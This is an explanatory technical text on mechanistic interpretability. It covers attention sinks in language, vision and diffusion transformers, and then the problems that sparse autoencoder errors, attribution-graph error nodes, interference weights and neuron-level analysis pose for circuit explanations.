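Tokens with massive activations usually receive a large share of the attention from later tokens. Researchers call a token an *attention sink* if it attracts that much attention regardless of its meaning, and it is usually the first token of the text. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) measured attention in GPT-2 small on 40-token passages of prose, mathematics and code. Excluding the first three layers and the last, an average of 56% of the attention from tokens in the second half of a passage went to the first token. Someone who drew a circuit from attention weights alone would connect most heads to that token.

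The usual explanation is that softmax makes a head attend somewhere even when it has nothing to contribute. If the head attends to a token with a very short value vector, it copies almost nothing into the residual stream.

In this invented example, a head places 0.95 of its attention on the sink and 0.05 on all the other tokens combined. The sink's value vector has length 0.2, and the other tokens' value vectors each have length 5. The table shows the length of each contribution to the head's output.

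| Change to the head | From the sink | From other tokens, at most |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Set the sink's value vector to zero | 0 | 0.25 |
| Remove the sink before the softmax | 0 | 5 |
| Lengthen the sink's value vector to 5 | 4.75 | 0.25 |

In the first row, the head is nearly off, since it writes a vector of length 0.44 at most, less than a tenth of what it could write. Setting the sink's value vector to zero makes little difference. Removing the sink before the softmax switches the head on, because the remaining weights must then sum to one and so grow by a factor of 20.

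A weight of 0.95 requires a large gap in attention scores. If n other tokens have equal scores, the sink's score must exceed theirs by ln(19n), or about 7.5 for 100 other tokens and 9.9 for 1,000.

### Dropping the first tokens from memory

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while looking for a way to run language models on very long texts. A model caches the key and value vectors of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the text, and one way to save memory is to keep only the most recent tokens. Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a book when its cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens, compared with 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

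Xiao and colleagues then replaced those four tokens with line breaks, and perplexity rose only to 5.60. The model evidently needed some tokens at the start of the text but hardly used the information in them.

Position also matters more than content in GPT-2 small. When Ran-Milo and colleagues zeroed the first token's embedding, its share of attention stayed at 56%. When they gave the token the second token's position encoding, the share fell to 2%. They traced the sink to massive activations that the first layer's MLP produces from the first position's encoding. The key matrices of later heads map these activations onto a direction that matches a fixed bias in the heads' queries. Setting the query biases to zero reduced the share to 25%. Many models have sinks but no query biases, so sinks must form in other ways too.

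How badly a model fails without its first tokens depends on how it was trained. Xiao and colleagues trained two small models, adding the same learned placeholder token to the start of every training text for only one of them. The model without the placeholder had a perplexity of 18.05 with the first four tokens in its cache and 27.87 with none of them. The model with the placeholder had a perplexity of 18.01 when that was the only initial token in its cache, and 1,235 without it.

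*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same dependence in models with 120 million parameters. If a special marker always came first in training, omitting it later raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed marker used whatever token came first as its sink, and its loss was about 2.7 with or without a marker.

### Switching a head off

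A head in the first layer of Gemma 7B is the clearest example of a head that uses a sink to stay inactive. Barbero and colleagues found that it attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker at the start of the text. Of the tokens they plotted, the marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest. The induction heads in GPT-2 small similarly attend to the first token when nothing repeats.

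Attention sinks often have short value vectors. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Llama 3 8B, the first token has a much longer residual stream vector than other tokens but much shorter keys and values. The first token attracts attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that on one task, softmax attention has no alternative to a sink. One token in each sequence is a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, and everywhere else it must output zero. The first token is a marker without content, which the average leaves out. For a model with a single attention layer, the proof works by contradiction:

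1. Suppose that at some position without the trigger, the layer gives a substantial share of its attention to ordinary tokens.
2. The output there must be close to zero. The proof rules out that the tokens' contributions cancel, so the value matrix must shrink their vectors to almost nothing.
3. The layer uses the same value matrix at the trigger, where it now can't reproduce the average of those tokens.

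The layer must therefore give nearly all its attention to the marker whenever the trigger is absent. For a network with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. If ReLU replaces softmax, the weights no longer have to sum to one, and a model can solve the task without a sink. The theorems show that a sink can be the only way for softmax attention to do nothing on some inputs and something useful on others. They cover only networks made entirely of attention layers that solve this task almost perfectly, so they don't show that a language model must have sinks.

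Some sinks can't switch a head off because their value vectors are too long. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers. One kind, mostly in early and middle layers, had a value vector less than a fifth as long as an ordinary one. The other kind, which they call a *broadcast* sink, was mostly in deeper layers. Its value vector had ordinary length, and the head added nearly the same vector to every part of the image.

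They confirmed the difference by intervening on the sinks and measuring how much the image's final representations changed. For sinks with short value vectors, setting the value to zero had little effect, while blocking attention to the sink had a much larger one, as in the example above. For broadcast sinks, both interventions had a large effect. But replacing the sink's value with its average, or with the value from another image, had a much smaller effect than inserting an ordinary token's value. So these sinks mostly supply a constant, like C in the four-component network.

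### Limiting how much tokens mix

Barbero and colleagues think sinks are useful because they stop tokens from becoming too similar. Each attention head mixes information between tokens, and repeated mixing can erase the differences between them. As a rough illustration, suppose every layer moved each token's vector 10% of the way toward the average of all the tokens. After 50 layers, only 0.5% of the original differences would remain. If a sink absorbed 95% of the attention and contributed nothing, each layer would move the vectors 0.5% of the way, and 78% of the differences would remain.

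This is compatible with switching heads off, since a head that is nearly off hardly mixes anything. It adds a reason why a deep model would need so many heads to be off at once. Barbero and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence:

- They changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the other tokens' representations when they had removed the marker at the start.
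- The share of heads that give the first token more than 80% of their attention was 46% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70-billion-parameter version and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter version, which has about four times as many layers as the smallest.
- Small models trained on texts of 128 tokens developed almost no sinks, and models trained on longer texts developed more, until the effect leveled off.

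The Gemma test is hard to interpret because removing the marker may have put the model in a state that never occurred in training. The Llama models differ in every dimension of size, so the increase in sinks may not be due to depth.

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* gives sinks and massive activations separate roles in this account. Sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between ordinary tokens and the sink. In one experiment, suppressing the massive activations weakened the sinks, but the sinks returned when the sink's value vector was removed as well. This fits the account, because a sink without a value vector has nothing to mix into other tokens.

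### Short distances and depth

Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed that heads with sinks otherwise attend mostly to nearby tokens. They suggest a different use for the sink, which is to let such a head ignore distant text when it isn't useful. To test this, they trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and varied which positions counted toward the training loss. They measured sinks by the share of heads that give the first token more than a set fraction of their attention.

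| Positions that counted | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 12.4 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 10.6 |

When the model was trained to predict only tokens that came after a long text, sinks became rare. This fits poorly with the idea that sinks mainly prevent excessive mixing, because a long text gives a head more tokens to mix. The result doesn't directly contradict Barbero and colleagues' experiment with text length, since all their models also learned to predict tokens near the start of a text. Sinks may form only when training includes both some predictions from short contexts and texts longer than 128 tokens.

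Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, propose that sinks help organize a model's computation by depth. In their account, early layers mix information broadly, middle layers use sinks to limit mixing while they compress the tokens' representations into fewer dimensions, and late layers refine each token's prediction with more selective attention. In models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, sinks and compression appeared together when the first token developed massive activations. The account may also explain why middle layers give the best representations for tasks such as comparing texts, while generating text benefits from all layers.

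The compression is weaker evidence than it seems. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a single massive activation is enough to make the whole set of token vectors count as compressed, so their measure could register compression even if the ordinary tokens stayed as varied as before. Not every working transformer goes through compression, either. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) found no clear compression phase in models with gated attention, which also had much weaker sinks.

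### Does a model have to have sinks?

Llama 2 13B fails without its first tokens, which shows that this trained model needs its sinks. To find out whether language models in general must have them, researchers have to train new models from scratch with a changed design or training method, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues did with their 7-billion-parameter models.

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
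|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Also normalize each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Replace normalization with a bounded function | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Count errors only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Add a fixed gate to each channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Add an input-dependent gate to each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Add an input-dependent gate to each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

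Extra normalization cut the largest activation by 86% and left the sinks almost unchanged. Counting errors only at later positions made sinks rare, while the largest activation grew tenfold. Sinks and massive activations can therefore exist separately, even though massive activations help create sinks in ordinary models.

Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, suggest why attention sinks and massive activations usually occur together. Many later tokens attend to the sink, so their training signals add up there. Normalization weakens the signal passing back through a long vector, so a massive activation may reduce this buildup. Chen and Yao trained models with about 100 and 300 million parameters in which they weakened the signal passing back through short value vectors. The sinks remained and the massive activations shrank, as they had predicted.

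The input-dependent gates come from Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, a study led by Alibaba's Qwen team. Like Nam and colleagues' gates, these scale a head's output y, but the amount varies with the input:

y′ = y · sigmoid(x · W)

Here x is the normalized residual stream at the current token and W is a learned matrix. A gate close to 0 switches the head off without a sink. In a model with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token, gating each channel reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Perplexity fell from 6.026 to 5.761.

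Some gates failed to remove sinks. The first token still received 36.4% of the attention with a gate that didn't depend on the input, and 45.1% with a gate that could only vary between 0.5 and 1. It received 29.7% with a gate on the value vectors, which depends on the token the head attends to instead of the current one. So a gate replaces a sink only if it can close almost completely and can do so for some current tokens and not others. This is the best evidence that switching heads off is a large part of what sinks do.

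The lower perplexity does not show that sinks were hurting the model's performance. The gate that ignored the input also lowered perplexity, to 5.917, but left most of the sink attention in place. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the nonlinear step that a gate adds. The benefit was larger on long texts. After they extended the models' context to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark and the standard model scored 31.7. They suspect that sinks adapt poorly when the position encoding changes, but they have no rigorous explanation.

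Another way to avoid sinks is to let the attention weights sum to something other than one. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid that scores each token separately, and no sinks emerged in models with up to 1 billion parameters.

Removing one kind of sink can also produce more of another. When Fesser and colleagues added gates to a vision transformer, sinks with short value vectors fell from 0.25 per image to none, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. The gates let heads switch off, but the model still had to share a common signal across the image. Adding a separate pathway for that signal reduced broadcast sinks to 0.53 per image.

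### Suppressing sinks in an image generator

In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) suppressed sinks in Stable Diffusion 3, which turns a text prompt into an image by removing noise in steps. The model's sinks are almost never at the first position, and shift between layers and steps within a narrow range of mostly text tokens. Wu and Summa therefore found the most-attended token separately for each head at each step, then lowered its score until it received almost no attention. They generated images from 553 prompts with and without this change, using the same random starting noise.

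They used CLIP-T to measure how well each image matched its prompt, and a model called HPS-v2 to predict which images people would prefer. They had decided in advance to treat a CLIP-T change below 0.002 as negligible.

| Suppressed tokens | Change in CLIP-T | Change in HPS-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top token in one layer | −0.0005 | +0.0003 |
| Top token in three layers | +0.0009 | +0.0001 |
| Top five tokens in one layer | +0.0011 | −0.0020 |

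Only the two changes in the last row were statistically significant, and both were small. But suppressing sinks changed the images' appearance about six times as much as suppressing the same number of random tokens. The sinks therefore help determine which image the model makes, but the model doesn't need them to make one that fits the prompt.

These sinks are also much weaker than those in language models. Even in the layer with the strongest sinks, the top token received on average only 9.5% of a head's attention. Blocking it makes the remaining weights about 10% larger, whereas in the earlier example they became 20 times larger. The result is a good reason not to equate attention with importance, but it is weak evidence about what would happen in a language model whose heads are mostly inactive. Wu and Summa also note that finer tests might find errors in the composition of the images.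 *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) adds that it is unclear how far such findings apply to image generators that produce one token at a time.

### Drawing sinks in a circuit

A head's attention to a sink is not enough reason to draw an arrow from that sink. An analyst can better measure what the head copies by multiplying the value vector by the attention weight and the head's output matrix. If the result is small, the analyst can mark the head as off on these prompts and leave the arrow out.

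The prompt can make this harder to judge. If a prompt begins "Mary and John went to the store" and the right answer is "Mary", then "Mary" is also the first token, so attention to it could mean that a head is copying the name or that the head is inactive. Starting the prompt with another word, such as "When", separates the two possibilities.

If the sink's contribution is large, the next step is to replace its value vector with those from other prompts, with the attention weights held fixed. If the behavior persists, the analyst can replace the value vector with a constant, but the constant has to stay in the circuit. Its effect can differ between tokens, because a head may give the sink 0.95 of its attention at one token and 0.30 at another.

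In a language model, the first token can attend only to itself, so its value vector can't contain information about the rest of the text. If every prompt starts with the same marker, that vector is always identical, and swapping it between prompts changes nothing. A sink at a later period or newline can carry information about the text before it, and a sink in a vision transformer can carry information about the whole image, so swapping the value vectors of these sinks between inputs can test whether the model uses that information.

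When testing a circuit, the analyst should keep the sink token in the softmax even if the diagram omits it. Deleting the token would activate heads that were inactive and make them seem relevant to the behavior. A diagram can leave out an inactive head, but without the queries and keys that direct its attention to the sink, the head would produce a different output. An explanation of why the head is inactive on these prompts and not on others therefore has to include those queries and keys.

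## Can many small or unexplained effects be discarded together?

Leaving one inactive head out of a circuit diagram barely affects its accuracy, but a model may have hundreds of components that each write very little and together write a lot. Suppose 10 components each add 0.2 to a logit difference and another 400 each add 0.005, so each group contributes 2.0 of the total 4.0. A researcher who drops every component with an effect below 0.01 loses half the logit difference, even though omitting any one of them changes it by only about 0.1%.

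The loss is this large because the small effects all have the same sign. If each of the 400 were equally likely to be positive or negative, their sum would typically be about 0.1, and dropping them would hardly matter. An effect of 0.005 may be too small to distinguish from measurement noise, so removing all 400 at once is a better check than measuring each one separately. This check can still miss large effects that cancel, like those of P and Q earlier.

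A cutoff on the combined effect limits how much of the behavior is lost. If the researcher adds components from largest to smallest until they account for 80% of the total effect, the explanation includes all 10 large components and 240 of the small ones. It loses only a fifth of the behavior but has 250 parts instead of 10.

### How one feature can spread over many neurons

Small effects are common partly because a network can spread one feature across many neurons. Suppose a feature of strength f appears as an activation of 0.1f in each of 100 neurons. A later layer recovers f by multiplying each activation by 0.1 and adding the results, which gives 100 × 0.1 × 0.1f = f. Removing one neuron lowers this sum by 1%, but removing all 100 reduces it to zero. A researcher who tests the neurons one at a time and discards any with an effect below 2% would therefore discard all 100.

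The usual explanation for such patterns is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A two-dimensional space fits only two directions at right angles, but it can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one of the three is active with strength 1, a layer that reads either of the others receives −0.5 instead of 0. Researchers call this unwanted signal *interference*.

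Interference is weaker in spaces with many dimensions, where two random directions are nearly at right angles. In 4,096 dimensions, one active feature typically changes the reading of another by about 0.016, and 100 active features together change it by about 0.16. A network can therefore represent many extra features as long as few of them are active at once.

If features overlap like this, a neuron is a poor unit for deciding what is relevant. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a small trained model and argued that each feature has a more consistent meaning than a neuron. If we use features as the components, an effect spread over 100 neurons becomes one large effect. But the features never add up exactly to the original activation, which leaves a new remainder.

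### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation x as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ · dᵢ + b + e

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, b is a constant and e is the *reconstruction error*. Training rewards both a small error and a small number of active features, and these goals conflict. An explanation in terms of features leaves e out, which would be safe if e were random noise that the rest of the model ignored.

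The error has a lot of structure. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined hundreds of existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Linear functions of the original activation generally explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size and, depending on the autoencoder, 15% to 72% of the variation in the error vector itself.

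The predictable, *linear* part probably includes features that the autoencoder has not learned, so a larger dictionary should reduce it. The unpredictable, *nonlinear* part may be harder to reduce. When Engels and colleagues compared autoencoders of increasing size with about the same number of active features, the total error shrank, but in the middle layers the nonlinear part stayed about the same. When they trained a new autoencoder on each part, the one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were somewhat harder to interpret.

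Specializing the dictionary has a similar result. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on clinical text left a smaller error on such text than general-purpose ones, but a larger share of that error was nonlinear.

Leaving the error out also makes the model's predictions worse. Engels and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with their reconstructions, then added back either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error. Each part restored some of the lost performance, roughly in proportion to its size. The nonlinear part therefore affects the model's predictions, even though nobody yet knows what it represents.

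An earlier researcher called these errors "pathological" because inserting a reconstruction did more damage than adding a random vector of the same length as the error. Follow-up studies found that this gap disappeared when the comparison vector pointed along the difference between two real activations. As in ablation, the result depends on the choice of replacement. A random vector probably falls mostly in directions that later layers hardly use, so it does too little damage to be a fair comparison. The errors seem to be about as harmful as other changes of the same size in directions that the model does use.

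Engels and colleagues had limited success in reducing the error. A better way to choose which features to activate lowered the unexplained variance by 3–5%, but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Features from the components that feed into layer 20 could predict up to about 10% of the error. Someone tracing a circuit could use this to attribute a little of the error to earlier features, but most of it would remain unexplained.

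### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

Another option is to keep the error in the explanation and report how much depends on it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) for individual predictions of a small 18-layer model and of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a *cross-layer transcoder*, which learns to reproduce what the MLPs write to the residual stream. Each of its features reads the stream at one layer and can help reproduce the MLP output of that layer and all later ones.

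| Model | Features | Average active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

An error of 11.5% can be enough to change the model's top prediction. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs, its top-ranked token matched the original model's on only about 50% of prompts. The test was harder than average because they had excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident. But errors in one layer also change the inputs to the next, and they can build up.

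To explain one prediction, they therefore correct the errors on that prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its attention weights, normalization divisors and MLP outputs.
2. Replace each MLP with the transcoder's features.
3. At every layer and token, add a fixed vector equal to the error, so that the total matches the original MLP output.
4. Hold the attention weights and divisors at their recorded values.

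The result gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt. It is linear apart from the thresholds at which features switch on, so the input to each feature is a sum of separate contributions. An *attribution graph* shows these contributions as connections between four kinds of node: input tokens, active features, errors and output logits. The strength of a connection is the activity of its source multiplied by a weight. An *error node* has outgoing connections but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph accounts for it.

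Matching the output proves little here, because the error nodes would make the output match even if the transcoder reproduced nothing. Ameisen and colleagues therefore report two scores. The *completeness score* is the share of the inputs to influential nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than errors. The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens.

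Suppose the output depends on a chain of three steps, and at each step 80% of the input comes from explained sources. Completeness is 0.80, but the replacement score is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. Separate transcoders tend to produce longer chains, so more of the influence passes through an error at some step.

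### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph before reading it. They ignore the signs of the connections and scale the inputs of every node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of connection strengths, the influence of each node on every other node through paths of any length is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

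where A² covers paths of two steps, A³ covers paths of three, and I is the identity matrix. By default, they keep the nodes with the most influence on the output until these account for 80% of the total, then keep the connections that carry 98% of the influence that remains. This is a cutoff on the combined effect, like the one that kept 250 of the 410 components. Ignoring signs also prevents opposite influences from canceling in the score.

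The completeness score can count pruned nodes as errors. For one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, it changed with the threshold as follows:

| Node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The smallest graph averages about 0.02 of completeness per node. Going from 137 nodes to 236 adds only 0.0004 per extra node, but 0.04 in total. These figures show no point beyond which extra nodes stop mattering, and Ameisen and colleagues say they set their thresholds by hand to keep graphs readable.

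The simplified diagrams in their case studies leave out even more. They often exclude features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those that detect that a prompt is a math problem. These features are like the parts of GPT-2 that make a name likely without favoring "Mary" over "John".

Sometimes the errors hide what caused a behavior. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled letters, and it refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

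A graph of active features can also miss a feature whose inactivity affects the model's answer. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features don't appear in the graph, even though their inactivity is part of why it answers. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about known and invented names. They also suggest looking for features that would become active after a single ablation, which is similar to searching for backup heads.

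To test the graphs, they ablated features in the original model and measured the effect on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs assigned. They also applied the same perturbations to the original model and the corrected replacement. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over further layers. The fixed error vectors are probably one reason, since real errors would change with the inputs. A graph that accounts for a prediction quite well can therefore still be unreliable for predicting the effects of editing the model.

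### Putting attention back into the graph

Holding the attention weights fixed leaves out why each head attends where it does. For example, the passage "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" should continue with "Sally". The attribution graph connects the first "Sally" to the prediction, but it omits the interesting part of the computation, which is that heads attend to that token by matching the current "Aunt" to the one before "Sally".

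The same thing happens when the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks the text after "(B)", but it doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation made their graphs essentially useless in many cases.

An attention score can be divided into contributions too. It is the product of a query and a key, and with fixed normalization each of these is a linear function of the residual stream at one token. If both streams are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

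score = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ · Mᵢⱼ · kⱼ

where qᵢ is the strength of feature i at the current token, kⱼ is the strength of feature j at the earlier token, and Mᵢⱼ is how strongly the head responds to the pair. In the example, we would expect a large term for "this token is Aunt" paired with "the previous token was Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues proposed this approach in 2025 but had not built it into their graphs. With about 100 active features at each token, a single score has 10,000 terms, so restoring attention makes the problem of small effects worse.

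In a later Anthropic study, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) included these pairs for a one-layer transformer. They treated each pair of tokens or positions as a separate connection, which gave about 105 million connections for the model's four heads. To estimate the effect of removing one, they calculated how the softmax would redistribute the head's attention. The connection counts as having no effect if the attention moves to a token from which the head copies the same thing. Their formula is approximate when a token occurs more than once in the text, and it assumes that the change in attention doesn't switch any MLP features on or off.

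### Interference weights in a one-layer transformer

The main aim of that study was to find out which of a network's connections do useful work. The model has 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and no normalization. Turner and colleagues fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to its MLP, then rewrote the model as direct connections between tokens, positions, features and output logits. They call the strength of such a connection a *virtual weight*. For example, the virtual weight from the token "IN" to the output "utions" is the product of two vectors:

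V(IN → utions) = embedding(IN) · unembedding(utions)

The model has about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times its number of parameters, so training can't adjust each one independently. Moving the embedding of "IN" to make "E" more likely also changes the connection from "IN" to every other output. As a result, some unrelated tokens end up with strong connections. An *interference weight* is a connection of this kind that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior.

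In this example, the model reads "ACETYLCHOLIN" and correctly predicts "E", completing the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The last token it reads is "IN", and the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output goes to "utions", which would produce "ACETYLCHOLINutions". The highest-scoring tokens from the other parts of the model are also strange: "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the MLP. The model gets the right answer because "E" is the only token that every path scores fairly highly.

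Someone reading the weights might suppose that the model knows a context in which "utions" follows "IN". To check such guesses, Turner and colleagues measured two properties of a virtual weight. Its *effectiveness* is how much it changes the model's output, whether for better or worse. They estimate the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight as

effectiveness = ½ · E[Varₚ(a)]

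where a lists how much the weight adds to each logit, and Varₚ is the variance of those amounts, weighted by the predicted probabilities. For a weight w that connects a token directly to one logit, this simplifies to

effectiveness = ½ · w² · E[s² · p(1 − p)]

where s is 1 when the token is present and 0 otherwise, and p is the predicted probability of the output in question.

The factor p(1 − p) explains how a large weight can have almost no effect. Suppose one weight of 3 points to an output with a probability of 0.00001, and another weight of 1 points to an output with a probability of 0.3. When the source token is present, the first has an effectiveness of 0.000045 and the second 0.105. The smaller weight is over 2,000 times as effective because the larger one promotes a token that the rest of the model already makes very unlikely.

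The *helpfulness* of a weight is the average rise in the loss when it is removed, so a positive value means that the weight improves predictions overall. Removing the weight of 1 in the last example raises the loss by 0.79 when its output is correct and lowers it by 0.21 when it isn't. If the output is correct 30% of the time, the weight's helpfulness is 0.3 × 0.79 − 0.7 × 0.21 = 0.09. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of text to tell which effect is larger. Turner and colleagues calculated effectiveness for every virtual weight on 537 million tokens, but could measure helpfulness for only some of the weights.

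The weight from "IN" to "utions" made predictions worse whenever it affected them, because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Its effectiveness was about a thousandth that of the strongest weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out of the top group and "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

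### Size is a poor guide to relevance

Large virtual weights were sometimes misleading. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights helpfully promote pieces of Chinese characters. Another responds mainly to the ends of French words, but its largest weights, which point to Arabic script, were ineffective and harmful.

A third feature activates at line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive inputs come from token positions. Position information reaches the feature both directly and through attention, and the two signals nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant input. The weights most useful for explaining when the feature activates include a weak positive one from line breaks and strongly negative ones from other whitespace. Line breaks and other whitespace receive similar signals through attention, but the negative weights counteract that signal at other whitespace,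 so the feature is strongly active only at line breaks. A reader who looked only for large positive inputs would have discarded these weights.

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective.

| Weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in *nats*. An increase of 0.011 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1%, and an increase of 0.070 nats lowers it by about 7%. Removing the smallest weights did much more damage at every level of pruning than removing the weights with the least effect.

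Removing the first 70%, about 232 million weights, degrades performance by only 0.011 nats. Removing the next 15%, about 50 million weights, degrades it by over five times as much. Each of those 50 million weights accounts for roughly a billionth of a nat, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the damage from removing them together. When Turner and colleagues removed 99%, which left about as many weights as the original model has parameters, performance suffered badly.

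No clear gap appeared between effective and ineffective weights, so there was no natural place to stop. The effectiveness of the weights from "IN" to the outputs varied continuously over ten orders of magnitude. Almost all of the most effective weights in the model were helpful, and in each family of connections the most effective helpful weight was at least about ten times as effective as any harmful one. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed, so effectiveness alone couldn't separate them.

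The helpful weights were also too numerous to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average effect. When Turner and colleagues counted only those whose effect was clearly above zero, tens of percent still qualified. That corresponds to tens of millions of helpful weights in a model with 2.9 million parameters.

Accepting some loss would shorten the list. The top 2.4% of all virtual weights account for 90% of the helpful weights' summed individual benefits, and the top 13.6% account for 99%. But 2.4% is still about 8 million weights. Adding up the benefits is valid only if removing one weight doesn't change the benefit of another, which Turner and colleagues don't expect to hold.

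They conclude that filtering weights more cleverly won't produce a short description of this model. They think different units might, such as ones that group tokens by language or part of speech, but nobody has found such units yet. The model is also unusually small and simple, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. Imperfect features can't explain the "utions" example, though, because that connection runs directly from a token to a logit. The same problem should affect connections between the units of a parameter decomposition, which also interact through the residual stream.

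An explanation of what the model has learned can leave out an interference weight, but we can't delete that weight from the model on its own. A virtual weight is a product of vectors that many other connections share, so no single parameter corresponds to "IN → utions". Predicting the model's exact probabilities, including its mistakes, requires counting the harmful weights too.

Measuring helpfulness takes too much computation for large models, so for the 18-layer model Ameisen and colleagues used a less demanding method that reduces a virtual weight if its two features are rarely active together. This made the connections of a feature for naming games much easier to interpret. However, the method can discard a connection through which one feature reliably suppresses another, because the suppression prevents the two from being active together.

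### Are single neurons clearer than they seemed?

In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic argued that the field had given up on individual neurons too early. If they are right, an explanation may not need a feature dictionary for the MLPs. The output of an MLP is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, so using neurons as the components leaves no reconstruction error.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire made the broadest case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), which treats the positive and negative activations of a neuron as two separate *poles*. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, by contrast, the rater could not form any hypothesis about the median neuron.

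Cammarata thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seem to have several unrelated jobs. In this account, a neuron starts with one job and extends it step by step. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The 90% estimate depends on how many weak activations one counts. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. So the claim that a neuron has one job depends partly on how weak an activation must be before one ignores it.

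Anthropic's evidence covers both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" to the output in both cases.

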